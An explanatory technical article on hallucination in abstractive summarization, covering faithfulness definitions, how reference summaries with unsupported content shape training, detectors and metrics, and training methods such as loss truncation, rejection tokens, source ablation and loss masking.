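# Training summarization models on hallucination labels

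## What a hallucinated summary is and how training produces one

Automatic summarization produces a shorter version of a document that keeps its important content. Extractive summarizers copy sentences from the document, while abstractive summarizers write new ones. Language models usually summarize abstractively, so they can write something the document does not support, which researchers call a hallucination. Since 2020, researchers have developed training methods that label the hallucinated parts of summaries and use these hallucination labels to change what a model learns.

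### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if the source document (the text to be summarized) supports everything in the summary, whether or not it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains at least one span, or run of words, that the document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document count as supported. One of the paper's examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's own summary gave the year of the election, 2016, which is correct but counts as a hallucination because it appears nowhere in the article.

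An intrinsic hallucination distorts content in the document. One system summarizing the Goldsmith article called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but nothing in the article indicates that Khan had held the office. An extrinsic hallucination adds content from outside the document, as when another system changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel. The correct year is also extrinsic because it does not appear in the article.

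Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true information that is missing from the source document. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions when they improve the summary. Requiring the document to support everything in the summary is stricter, but it has a practical advantage for training because a person or a program can check for support with the document alone, while checking truth takes outside sources.

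An invented case makes the definitions concrete. A local news item covers a council's vote to close a library, with the day of the vote, the closing date and the expected saving. It contains nothing about protests. The summary reads:

> Millbrook council voted Tuesday to close the Marsh Lane library in June, saving £90,000 yearly despite street protests.

This library summary has 20 tokens if every word and punctuation mark counts as one (real models split text a little differently). Three are unsupported: "despite", "street" and "protests". Twelve carry facts that the news item supports: "Millbrook", "council", "voted", "Tuesday", "close", "Marsh", "Lane", "library", "June", "saving", "£90,000" and "yearly". The remaining five ("to", "the", "in", the comma and the full stop) are neutral because they state no facts of their own. The mention of protests is an extrinsic hallucination. If the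 summary had swapped the dates and put the vote in June, that error would be intrinsic.

### How the training loss rewards invention

Ordinary training gives the model a document together with a reference summary, a human-written or web-collected text that serves as the target. The model works from left to right. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the document *x* and the target tokens before that position. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model to make the target tokens as probable as possible. For the 20 tokens *y*₁ to *y*₂₀ of the library summary, the quantity it minimizes is

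L = − log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(y₂₀ | x, y₁, …, y₁₉)

and for a summary of any length

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Each term depends only on the probability of one target token, whether or not the document supports that token, so "protests" counts the same as "library."

Suppose that the library summary is a reference, written by a reporter who had seen the protests. Suppose also that a half-trained model gives probability 0.5 to each of the 17 supported and neutral tokens, which it can work out from the document or from grammar, and 0.02 to each of the three unsupported ones. Each of the 17 then adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms), or 11.8 in all. Each of the three adds 3.91, or 11.7 in all. So 15% of the tokens produce half of the loss. The push on the model is lopsided too. The derivative of a term with respect to the target token's raw score,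 the number that the model converts into a probability, is p − 1. That is −0.98 for an unsupported token and −0.5 for the others, so training pushes about twice as hard toward each word about the protests as toward each word about the library. (Some methods turn this pattern to use and treat an unusually high loss as a sign of a bad reference, with no labels at all.)

The news item contains no evidence of protests. Unless the model memorizes this pair, it can lower its loss on those tokens only by making protests more probable whenever a document is about a council closing something. Over many thousands of pairs, it learns a general habit of adding a plausible year, first name or public reaction. It will then add protests to a summary of another closure that nobody protested.

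### How common such references are

XSum, the news dataset that much of this research relies on, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the introductory sentence that the journalist placed above the article, and often contains information missing from the rest of the article.

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and collected the reference summary and the outputs of four systems for each. Three annotators, trained in two pilot studies, read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs. They marked every unsupported span and classed it as intrinsic or extrinsic, under strict instructions to ignore other aspects of the summary's quality. The table gives the share of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

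| Source of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists (reference) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Recurrent network that can copy source words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Pretrained Transformer | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

More than three quarters of the training targets contained something that the model could not have found in the article. This count is cautious because all three annotators had to agree that a word was hallucinated. But one such word was enough to classify the whole summary as hallucinated, so the figures do not measure how much of each summary was wrong.

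In a second round, the annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the systems' 1,869 hallucinated summaries were true. For the pretrained Transformer, 73.1% of all summaries were hallucinated and 7.8% were hallucinated but true, so roughly one in ten hallucinated summaries was true. For the copying network, it was about one in thirty. Maynez and colleagues left the references out of this round because they presumed the journalists were right. The contrast between the journalists' additions and the models' seems to be the most important result in the study. The journalists added facts they knew, while the models learned to add information without learning the facts needed to make it accurate.

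Bad references do not explain all hallucinations. Intrinsic hallucinations were more than twice as common in the systems' summaries as in the journalists', which suggests that the models misread the article. Many of these errors would remain even if the references were labeled perfectly.

XSum is also an extreme case. In human ratings reported in *FEQA* (2020), models trained on XSum were significantly less faithful than models trained on CNN/DM, a set of CNN and Daily Mail articles on which models learn to copy most of their wording. Two of the models trained on XSum made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Leveraging Entailment Judgements in Cross-Lingual Summarisation*, cite manual checks of multilingual and cross-lingual datasets in which about 30% of summaries were unfaithful. A training method tested on XSum therefore has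 more unfaithful text to remove than on most other data, and its gains may not fully carry over.

### The size of a label and who assigns it

The smallest label in use covers one token. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) label each token 0 if it is faithful and 1 if it is hallucinated. They converted the XSum annotations to this form by majority vote and found that hallucinated tokens made up between 37.5% (the pretrained Transformer) and 52.9% (the convolutional network) of the systems' output. About three quarters of the summaries contained a hallucination, but around half or more of the text was faithful.

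For the library summary, the token labels are three 1s and seventeen 0s. A span label is a single mark from "despite" to "protests". Because the summary is one sentence long, a sentence label and a whole-summary label both mark all 20 tokens, including the 17 that aren't hallucinated. A claim label attaches to a statement that someone could check by itself, such as "there were street protests". Claims are convenient for checking but awkward for training, since one word can belong to several of them ("council" is part of nearly every claim in the example).

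Researchers often convert hallucination labels from one size to another. Combining token labels into a summary label is safe, because a summary with one hallucinated token is a hallucinated summary. Splitting a larger label into smaller ones loses precision. Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini label each sentence of a reference and then give that label to all its tokens, so the supported words in a hallucinated sentence are labeled as hallucinated too. The argument for larger labels is that people agree on them more easily. When Zhou and colleagues had machine translations annotated, agreement on Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was about 0.67 for whole sentences and 0.56 for tokens.

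People are the most trusted source of labels, but a training set like XSum has over 200,000 summaries, and nobody has paid for annotation on that scale. Most methods instead use a detector, a model or procedure that assigns labels automatically. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs without human labels. They deleted words from reference summaries and had BART, a pretrained model that restores damaged text, fill the gaps without access to the source document. They then marked the words that differed from the original as hallucinated and trained a classifier on these artificial examples. It reached an F1 (a score that penalizes both missed and false marks, with 1 as perfect) of about 0.6. A third option is to prompt a large language model to mark the unsupported parts.

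### Measuring the result

ROUGE, the oldest of the common measures, counts overlap with the reference summary in single words (ROUGE-1), pairs of neighboring words (ROUGE-2) or the longest sequence of words in the same order (ROUGE-L). It gives some indication of coverage, meaning how much of the important content a summary keeps. It is a poor measure of faithfulness, and when the reference is hallucinated, it can score a hallucinated summary above a faithful one. If the library summary is the reference, a model that repeats it word for word scores 1 on ROUGE-1, and a model that leaves out the protests scores about 0.91.

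Entailment scores come from a classifier that estimates the probability that the summary follows from the document. In the XSum study, entailment scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for ROUGE scores. Their accuracy depends heavily on how the classifier handles a long document. Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini tested several designs on 238 sentences that people had labeled, using a scale on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Comparing each summary sentence with the full document scored 64.9 on average, and first selecting the document sentences most likely to support it scored 77.8.

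AlignScore is a related measure that uses a model trained on several kinds of text-comparison tasks. It splits the document into chunks, scores each summary sentence against the chunk that best supports it, and averages these scores into a final score between 0 and 1.

A model can do very well on any score of this kind by copying the document's first sentence, as Maynez and colleagues pointed out for entailment. A gain in faithfulness therefore means little unless we also know how coverage and abstractiveness changed. Abstractiveness is how far the summary rewords the document instead of copying it.

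Newer work often uses a language model as a judge to decide whether the document supports the summary. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a judge that uses human-labeled examples of hallucinations. Human rating is still the standard for checking the other measures, but it can be noisy. Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini had three people rate faithfulness from 1 to 4 on 20 documents per language pair, and agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance) was only 0.27 for French documents and 0.15 for Chinese ones.

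### How often current models hallucinate

In November 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reported the newest figure, from an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the short answers that the search engine generates from web pages. One claim in nine had no support in the sources that the answer cited. The share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim must be higher. If each summary makes five claims and errors are independent, that share is about 45%.

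Most per-summary hallucination rates come from Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector and uses it to run a public leaderboard. In the current version, each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens and is told to use only the information in the passage. The detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything under 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The rate excludes refusals. When this version launched in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several stronger models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. Rates were much lower on the old leaderboard, and Vectara attributes the increase to the longer and harder articles in the new one.

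Hallucination rates depend on how they are measured as well as on the articles being summarized. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates under FaithJudge from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.85%. FaithJudge's documents and tasks differ from Vectara's, so the two sets of rates are not comparable. Newer models have since replaced most of those on both lists.

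*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials written by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unsupported claims were the main failure for all three models. Giving the models extra material from a database of medical research raised the faithfulness score by only 0.013.

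## Using high training loss in place of a label, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups tried to avoid using human labels or detectors. They instead treated an unusually high training loss, which has to be calculated anyway, as a sign that a reference summary contained unsupported text.

### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 titles from Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write news headlines, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source text. One title about a Microsoft release added "Thursday", though the source mentioned no day. Titles with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest, and more than 80% of titles with a loss above 40 had new facts. Loss truncation assumes that unsupported text is generally harder to predict, so the references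 with the highest losses should mostly be hallucinated.

Training starts in the ordinary way on all the data, because early losses are uninformative (everything is hard for an untrained model) and because even a hallucinated title can teach grammar. On Gigaword this stage took 100,000 updates. The program then keeps a record of the last 10,000 losses and finds the cutoff *q* that separates the highest share *c* of them from the rest. For another 100,000 updates, it sets the loss of every example above the cutoff to zero, so that those examples have no effect on the model. With *L* as the ordinary loss of a whole summary, the new loss is

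L_trunc = L if L < q, and 0 otherwise.

The mathematical case for this rests on the fact that ordinary loss has no upper limit, so a few nearly unpredictable references can dominate it. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, never exceeds 1 and is much less sensitive to bad data. It is hard to minimize directly, but Kang and Hashimoto proved that

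TV² ≤ ½ KL + 2c + c².

Here TV is the distance between the model's titles and all the human ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ordinary training reduces, between the model and the references that remain after dropping a share *c*. The bound is useful only for small *c*, because above about 0.41 the terms in *c* alone exceed 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The Gigaword experiments used *c* = 0.6, which by the paper's definition means dropping 60% of the titles, including at least 25 of every 65 that had no new facts.

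Crowd workers then rated how much of each title's information appeared in the article. The new method averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model using beam search (which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable) and 3.63 for the human titles. But the new method also used a filter, which sampled many titles and picked one from the most probable tenth. Kang and Hashimoto did not collect factuality ratings for the truncated model without the filter, or for the ordinary model with it, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from truncation. The filter also made the titles much less varied.

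### Testing the assumption on five datasets

The total loss of a summary is an imprecise sign of hallucination. A faithful summary as long as the library summary would also have a total loss of 23.5 if the model gave each token a probability of about 0.31, which slightly unusual wording could cause.

In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) checked how well high training loss identified hallucinated texts in XSum, CNN/DM and three simplification datasets: Cochrane (medical reviews with plain-language summaries), MedEasi (mostly medical sentences) and ASSET (general sentences). They counted a text as hallucinated if it contained an entity (a name, date, number or medical condition) that was absent from the source. They took a BART model already trained on XSum and trained it for one pass over each dataset.

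Before this training, the losses of faithful and hallucinated references were almost the same. Afterwards, the hallucinated references had a higher average loss on all five datasets (0.049 compared with 0.043 on XSum), but the two groups overlapped so heavily that no cutoff could separate them cleanly. The loss on non-entity words, which make up most of a reference, largely determined the total.

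The loss on entity words alone was a better guide on four of the datasets. On ASSET, unsupported entities had an average loss of 3.39 and supported ones 0.30. On XSum, unsupported entities had the lower average loss, 0.95 compared with 1.35 for supported ones, probably because the starting model had already trained on XSum's references and learned to predict the kinds of details that journalists add.

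Flores and Cohan used this in a finer-grained version of loss truncation. It adds up the loss over the entity tokens only,

s = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), for entity tokens yₜ,

and drops the whole example if *s* is above the cutoff. They also tried two ways of cleaning the data that make no use of the loss. One deletes each reference sentence that contains an unsupported entity, and the other deletes the whole document-summary pair. The table shows the share of output texts with at least one unsupported entity. The second column is the average loss on unsupported entities minus the average loss on supported ones.

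| Dataset | Entity loss gap | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Entity-loss truncation | Sentences deleted | Pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 1.26 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi | 1.63 | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET | 3.09 | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DM | 0.40 | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum | −0.41 | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

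The entity version beat the original on Cochrane and ASSET and did slightly worse on the rest. Flores and Cohan suspect the other three datasets were noisier. That doesn't fit Cochrane very well, since 68 of the 100 Cochrane references they checked had an unsupported entity, close to the 74 for CNN/DM. The loss gap seems to explain the results better. It was small or negative on CNN/DM and XSum, so the entity version had little signal to use there. On MedEasi, the original method had already brought the rate down to 4.6%.

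The improvement on Cochrane came with a drop in ROUGE-L, from 44.7 with ordinary training to 37.6 with loss truncation and 21.8 with the entity version, which suggests that the summaries lost useful content along with the invented dates. Each figure comes from a single run, and the entity version used a different cutoff setting from the original on three of the datasets.

Deleting sentences or pairs gave the lowest hallucination rates on CNN/DM and XSum. Both methods depend on a crude hallucination label, based only on whether the entity is in the source. On CNN/DM the difference was large, and ROUGE-L also rose, from 29.9 to 34.5.

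### Dropping single tokens

An earlier refinement applied the loss cutoff to individual tokens instead of whole summaries. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared copies of models saved at intervals during training. The models copied heavily at first. On XSum, factual errors increased gradually as training continued. In one reference summary, about a suspect package at a political office, the supported word "package" became probable early in training and the unsupported word "Party" only later.

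They therefore trained BART on XSum normally for 5,000 steps. For the next 5,000, they gave zero weight to every token with a loss above the median of the last 10,000 tokens, which they called down-weighting. According to their detector, the model made fewer errors than one trained normally throughout, with similar ROUGE scores and abstractiveness. Dropping whole summaries at the same cutoff brought no improvement. They attributed this to dilution, because an error typically covers three or four words of a 20-word summary.

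A median cutoff drops half of all tokens, so on a reference like the library summary it would drop about ten tokens to catch three. It can still miss invented tokens, because the rest of an invented phrase may have a low loss once its start is in the context. One XSum reference described the rugby player Jack Lam as a "flanker" with a "two-year" contract until 2018, but the article did not give his first name, his position or the contract's end date. The cutoff removed "Jack", "2018" and the first half of "flanker". It kept the second half of "flanker" and the word "year", because each was easy to predict from the token before it.

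Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Error Norm Truncation* that a high loss on one token is also ambiguous. The target may be wrong, the model may be undertrained, or there may be many good ways to continue. Suppose the target has probability 0.02, for a loss of 3.91. If 49 other tokens share the remaining 0.98 equally, many words would fit, and the target may well be one of them. If a single other token has all of it, the target looks like an error. Li and colleagues took the list of predicted probabilities, subtracted 1 at the target's position, and calculated the length of the resulting vector. The length is 0.99 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. They then marked the individual unsupported tokens in Kang and Hashimoto's 300 titles. Their measure separated these tokens from the others more clearly than the loss did, although some overlap remained.

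### An option to reject

Truncation hides doubtful tokens from the model, which learns nothing about when they occur. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, instead added a "reject" entry to the vocabulary. If *pₜ* is the probability of the target token and *rₜ* the probability of rejection, the loss is

L = − Σₜ [ (1 − rₜ) log( pₜ / (1 − rₜ) ) + α log(1 − rₜ) ].

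The fraction pₜ / (1 − rₜ) is the target's share of the probability left over for real tokens. Raising *rₜ* shrinks the first term but increases the second, a penalty scaled by α. With α = 1, the value in the main experiments, rejection lowers the loss only if the target's share is below 1/e, or about 0.37. For a token with a share of 0.5, the best *rₜ* is 0. For one with a share of 0.02, it is 0.74, which cuts the loss from 3.91 to 2.36. A high loss still triggers the method, but the model now learns which contexts tend to come before names and numbers that it cannot predict.

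Cao, Dong and colleagues applied this loss only to entity tokens, after a period of ordinary training. The trained model never outputs the reject token when it writes a summary, but the program can lower the scores of candidate summaries with high rejection probabilities. The table gives their results on 3,000 XSum articles. DAE is a detector trained on human annotations, and the third column comes from a classifier that looks for entities that are both unsupported and false.

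| Training method | Faithful (DAE) | False entities | Words not in the article | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.6% | 17.2% | 27.9% | 45.1 |
| Summary-level truncation, half dropped | 37.5% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 43.7 |
| Token-level truncation, half dropped | 36.6% | 17.8% | 25.3% | 42.2 |
| Rejection | 39.1% | 13.5% | 28.1% | 45.1 |
| Rejection, strongest penalty when writing | 43.4% | 10.8% | 29.0% | 41.4 |

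The row for token-level truncation uses the model that Goyal and colleagues trained. That model did worse here than in their own evaluation, with lower ROUGE, more copied words and no fewer false entities. Rejection improved faithfulness, and it reduced ROUGE or abstractiveness only when the penalty was added. Human raters who compared summaries of 150 articles preferred rejection with a moderate penalty to ordinary training by 39% to 23%, and to token-level truncation by 32% to 26%. The raters often disagreed (Fleiss's kappa was 0.31).

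On 835 human-labeled entities, the model rejected 77.6% of the 134 that were unsupported and false, 25.4% of the 118 that were unsupported but true, and 13.0% of the 583 that the article supported. It rejected about 53% of all the unsupported entities. It probably kept most of the unsupported but true ones because it could predict them from general knowledge.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

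MUFASSA, a method from Cao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Source Ablation for Faithful Summarization*, came closer to measuring support. It scores a token by how much its probability drops when the document loses the information behind it:

m(yₜ) = p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − p′(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here *x′* is a damaged copy of the document and *p′* comes from a summarizer trained on such copies. The damage depends on the type of word being scored. For names, the program masks all names in the document. For verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions, it shuffles the document's words, and for most other words it deletes the whole text. A score near zero means the model could have written the token without the information the damage removed.

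One of their examples is a summary that begins "Scottish Labour leader Kezia Dugdale". The article does not support the first name, which had a probability of 0.924 with the full article and 0.949 with the names masked, so its score was −0.025. The supported verb "make" had a probability of 0.168, which fell to 0.008 after shuffling, so its score was 0.160. Loss truncation would wrongly treat "make" as more likely to be hallucinated than "Kezia", because "make" has a loss of 1.78 and "Kezia" a loss of 0.08.

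The same pattern appeared on a larger scale. On 1,335 XSum summaries with human labels, probability alone scored 54.7 at separating faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, where 50 is chance. The difference in probabilities scored 64.8, which is better but still weak. On CNN/DM the two scores were nearly equal (68.5 and 69.2).

For training, Cao, Ma and colleagues ignored the loss on the lowest-scoring tokens. They also tried "word truncation", which deletes those tokens from the reference, so that "A 90-year-old man" becomes "A man". Without deletion, the model still learns to predict later words from a context that includes the invented ones. To keep the sentences readable, they deleted only proper nouns. Raters scored summaries of 80 XSum articles from 1 to 5. Average faithfulness was 3.32 for ordinary training, 3.41 for token-level loss truncation and 3.59 for word truncation. Coverage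 rose from 3.22 with ordinary training to 3.35 with word truncation, and coherence fell from 5.00 to 4.92. ROUGE-L fell by 2.5 points on XSum, perhaps because the references contain hallucinations. On CNN/DM the model copied longer passages than before, which may explain part of its higher entailment score there.

### What the model's probabilities could replace

Loss measures how predictable a text is, so it works as a substitute for a label when errors are arbitrary. In *MANTRA* (2025), researchers added random noise to data for summarizing computer code, and from the second training pass onward the losses of noisy and clean examples formed two distinct groups. But the unsupported details that journalists add to summaries are not random. A model that has learned their pattern gives them a low loss, while a supported but surprising word keeps a high one. A method has to use the source document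 to distinguish these two cases.

MUFASSA does this indirectly by testing whether a token depends on the document, but a token can depend on the document and still be wrong. For example, a summary that attaches the right name to the wrong event would probably pass the test, since the name would become less probable once the program masked it.

Dropping text also requires that plenty of good text remain. Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, worked with hospital notes in which, by their own checks, 59% of the reference sentences were unsupported. They found that filtering, which they define to include loss truncation, made models worse on small or noisy datasets like this one. Rewriting the unsupported sentences worked better.

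The errors have changed since then. In a manual check of 100 hallucinated statements from model summaries, *HALoGEN* (2025) traced 83% to misreading the source and 17% to outside facts, most of which came from smaller models. Removing high-loss references helps with added outside facts, so it would not prevent most hallucinations in stronger models.

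## Leaving labeled tokens out of the loss, 2020 to 2021

In 2020 and 2021, two research groups built detectors that check a text against its source document instead of relying on high loss. They used the detectors' labels for loss masking, which sets the loss to zero on tokens labeled as hallucinated so that the model does not learn to produce them. One group tested the method in machine translation and the other in summarization.

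### What masking changes

Loss masking gives each target token a weight *mₜ*, which is 0 if the token has a hallucination label and 1 if it does not:

L_mask = − Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

In the library summary, "despite", "street" and "protests" have a weight of 0, and the other 17 tokens have a weight of 1. If the model gives each of those three words a probability of 0.02 and each of the other tokens 0.5, as before, masking cuts the loss from 23.5 to 11.8. All of the remaining loss comes from tokens the model can predict from the news item or from grammar.

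Masking avoids training the model to produce the error, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid it. Under ordinary training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score of "despite" is −0.98, which strongly pushes the model to make the word more probable. Under masking, the derivative is 0. Suppose the model already tends to add a public reaction at this point and gives "despite" a probability of 0.3. The masked example does nothing at that position to lower that probability. Only other examples or an explicit penalty on the word would lower it.

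The masked words also stay in the context the model uses to predict later tokens. A faithful summary would stop after "yearly", but the target at that position is "despite", which is masked, so the model isn't trained to stop there. The full stop comes only after "protests", so the model learns to end a sentence that already contains the invented words.

Cao, Ma and colleagues, who developed MUFASSA, deleted words from references for this reason. In one of their examples, an article reported that the Welsh rugby player Hallam Amos needed a shoulder operation and hoped to return in February. An ordinary BART model's summary described him as "ruled out of the Six Nations", which the article did not support. The summary from a model trained with masking omitted the tournament but described him as out "for the rest of the season", which was also unsupported. The summary from the model trained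 with deletion described him as "injured" and included nothing more about his absence.

Their human ratings fit this explanation. When both methods used MUFASSA scores to choose tokens, average faithfulness was 3.45 out of 5 for masking and 3.59 for deletion. Masking had almost no effect on coverage (3.21, compared with 3.22) or coherence (4.97, compared with 5.00).

### Making labels by refilling gaps

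To get token labels without annotators, Zhou and colleagues removed a random share of the words in each reference summary, up to 40%, and replaced up to another 20% with random words. They then had BART fill the gaps without seeing the source document.

Next, the program compared BART's new sentence with the original by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It labeled each word of the new sentence 1 if turning that sentence back into the original meant deleting or replacing the word, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program removes "Tuesday" and "June" from the library summary and BART returns "Millbrook council voted unanimously to close the Marsh Lane library in September". The program then labels "unanimously" and "September" 1 and the other words 0.

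These labels can be wrong in both directions because the program compares the new sentence with the reference, not with the news item. If BART writes "shut" where the reference had "close", "shut" gets a 1 although the news item supports it. If BART keeps "protests" from the reference, the word gets a 0 although the news item does not support it. The second kind of mistake should be common on XSum, where most references contain unsupported words.

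The detector is RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, with a classifier on top that labels each token. During training, its input was the source document, the original reference and the refilled version. It could have solved the task by comparing the last two, so Zhou and colleagues randomly dropped words from the reference. After training, the detector takes only the source and the text to be checked.

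They tested it on the human-labeled XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues and on Chinese-to-English translations that three bilingual annotators had labeled. The table breaks down the average F1 of about 0.6. Its last column gives the F1 that a program would get by marking every token as hallucinated, calculated from the share of hallucinated tokens.

| Text checked | Hallucinated tokens | Detector's F1 | F1 from marking everything |
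|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, copying network | 46.1% | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Summaries, convolutional network | 52.9% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Summaries, Transformer without pretraining | 46.7% | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Summaries, pretrained Transformer | 37.5% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Translations, Transformer without pretraining | 18.1% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Translations, pretrained Transformer | 11.1% | 0.42 | 0.20 |

An F1 of 0.6 on summaries is much less impressive than it looks. The detector did better than chance, since 49.8% of the tokens it marked in the pretrained Transformer's summaries were hallucinated, compared with 37.5% of all tokens. It found 62.5% of the hallucinated tokens, but these figures imply that it also marked nearly 40% of the faithful ones. At those rates, it would mask about two of the three unsupported tokens in the library summary, along with six or seven of the other 17.

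A much simpler program, which marked a word if neither it nor a synonym appeared in the article, scored between 0.53 and 0.64 on the same summaries. Zhou and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens hurt the detector's performance, because it cut an average of 158 tokens from the end of each article. On translations, which are short enough to fit, the detector did far better than marking everything.

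### Masking in machine translation

Zhou and colleagues tested masking only in translation. They did not train a summarization model with their labels.

The main experiment used self-training, in which a teacher model translates untranslated text and a new model is trained on the translations. The teacher was trained on millions of Chinese-English sentence pairs from laws, news and subtitles, but only 870 from patents. It then translated Chinese patent text from a pool of 2.9 million sentences, and many translations were partly wrong. One sentence about driving samples through a flow channel became "driving samples pass the flow of people". The detector marked "people", and masking that word let the new model learn from the rest of the sentence.

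The table gives the results on 1,500 patent sentences. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The noise comes from randomly dropping, masking and shuffling words in the Chinese input, which is known to improve self-training.

| Training method | BLEU | Hallucinated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 16.1 | 13.7% |
| Self-training | 19.3 | 10.0% |
| Self-training with noise | 20.0 | 12.6% |
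| Self-training with loss truncation of whole sentences | 19.9 | 8.3% |
| Self-training with masking | 20.3 | 6.4% |
| Self-training with masking and noise | 21.0 | 7.3% |

Masking single tokens reduced hallucination more than dropping whole sentences, and it also improved the translations. The percentages come from the same detector that chose the tokens to mask, so they probably overstate the method's benefit. BLEU, which does not depend on the detector, was also higher with token masking.

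Zhou and colleagues also tried two ways of dealing with the masked words that remain in the context. Blanking out the model's internal representation of each labeled word did about as well as masking, with a BLEU of 20.6 and 6.4% hallucinated tokens. Deleting the labeled words before training did worse, probably because it left too many ungrammatical sentences. When Cao, Ma and colleagues later tested deletion on summaries, it did little harm to coherence.

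A second experiment used noisy sentence pairs collected from the web for Nepali and Sinhala. With 10 million English words of Sinhala data, ordinary training failed almost completely (a BLEU of 0.14), and masking raised the score to 5.18. With the same amount of Nepali data, both methods did badly, possibly because many of the pairs did not match at all, so their targets had no correct part to train on.

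These results do not carry over directly to XSum. A wrong word in a translation usually takes the place of a correct one, and most of the surrounding text is correct. An XSum reference may consist largely of background that is not in the article, and the detector was much less reliable on XSum.

### A detector for grammatical links

The other group worked on summaries, and its detector checks the links between words. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) gives the example "Seven games involving Nimes were arrested last November." The error is in the link between "games" and "arrested". The article reported that the former president of Nimes, a French football club, was arrested in November and that seven games were under investigation. Almost every word of the summary appears in the article, so a search for words that are not in the article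 would miss the error.

Grammarians call such a link a dependency arc. It joins a head word to a word that depends on it, and its label gives the relation between them, such as subject or modifier. A program called a parser finds the arcs in a sentence. In the example, the arc from "games" to "Seven" is supported, but the arc from "arrested" to "games" is not.

*Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) had introduced the method a year earlier. A dependency arc counts as supported if the source text entails the relation it expresses. There are only two labels, so arcs that the source contradicts and arcs that it never mentions both count as unsupported. The detector ignores arcs that carry little meaning, such as those to punctuation marks.

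The detector feeds the source *x* and the summary *h* together through a pretrained model *E*, which turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context. For an arc *a*, it joins the numbers for the head word, the dependent word and the relation label:

r_a = [E(x; h)_head ; E(x; h)_dependent ; E(label)].

It then multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights *W* and converts the result into probabilities for the two labels:

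p(supported or unsupported | a, x) = softmax(W r_a).

The detector classifies each arc separately, so one bad arc need not affect the labels of the rest. However, an arc connects two words, and an unsupported arc does not identify which of them is wrong (in the example, the mistake is "arrested", not "games"). To get word labels for masking, the method has to combine the results for all the arcs attached to each word. The detector also cannot detect omissions, because it examines only arcs that are in the summary.

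Labeling arcs by hand requires annotators who understand grammar, so the 2020 version used automatic labels. A model generated ten paraphrases of each of 20,000 sentences, ranked by probability. Goyal and Durrett assumed that the lowest-ranked paraphrases contained the most errors. They labeled an arc in those paraphrases as supported if it also occurred in the original sentence or in a trusted paraphrase. If it occurred in neither but did occur in the model's top-ranked paraphrase, they left it unlabeled. If it occurred in none of these, they labeled it unsupported. This produced about 520,000 labeled arcs for training.

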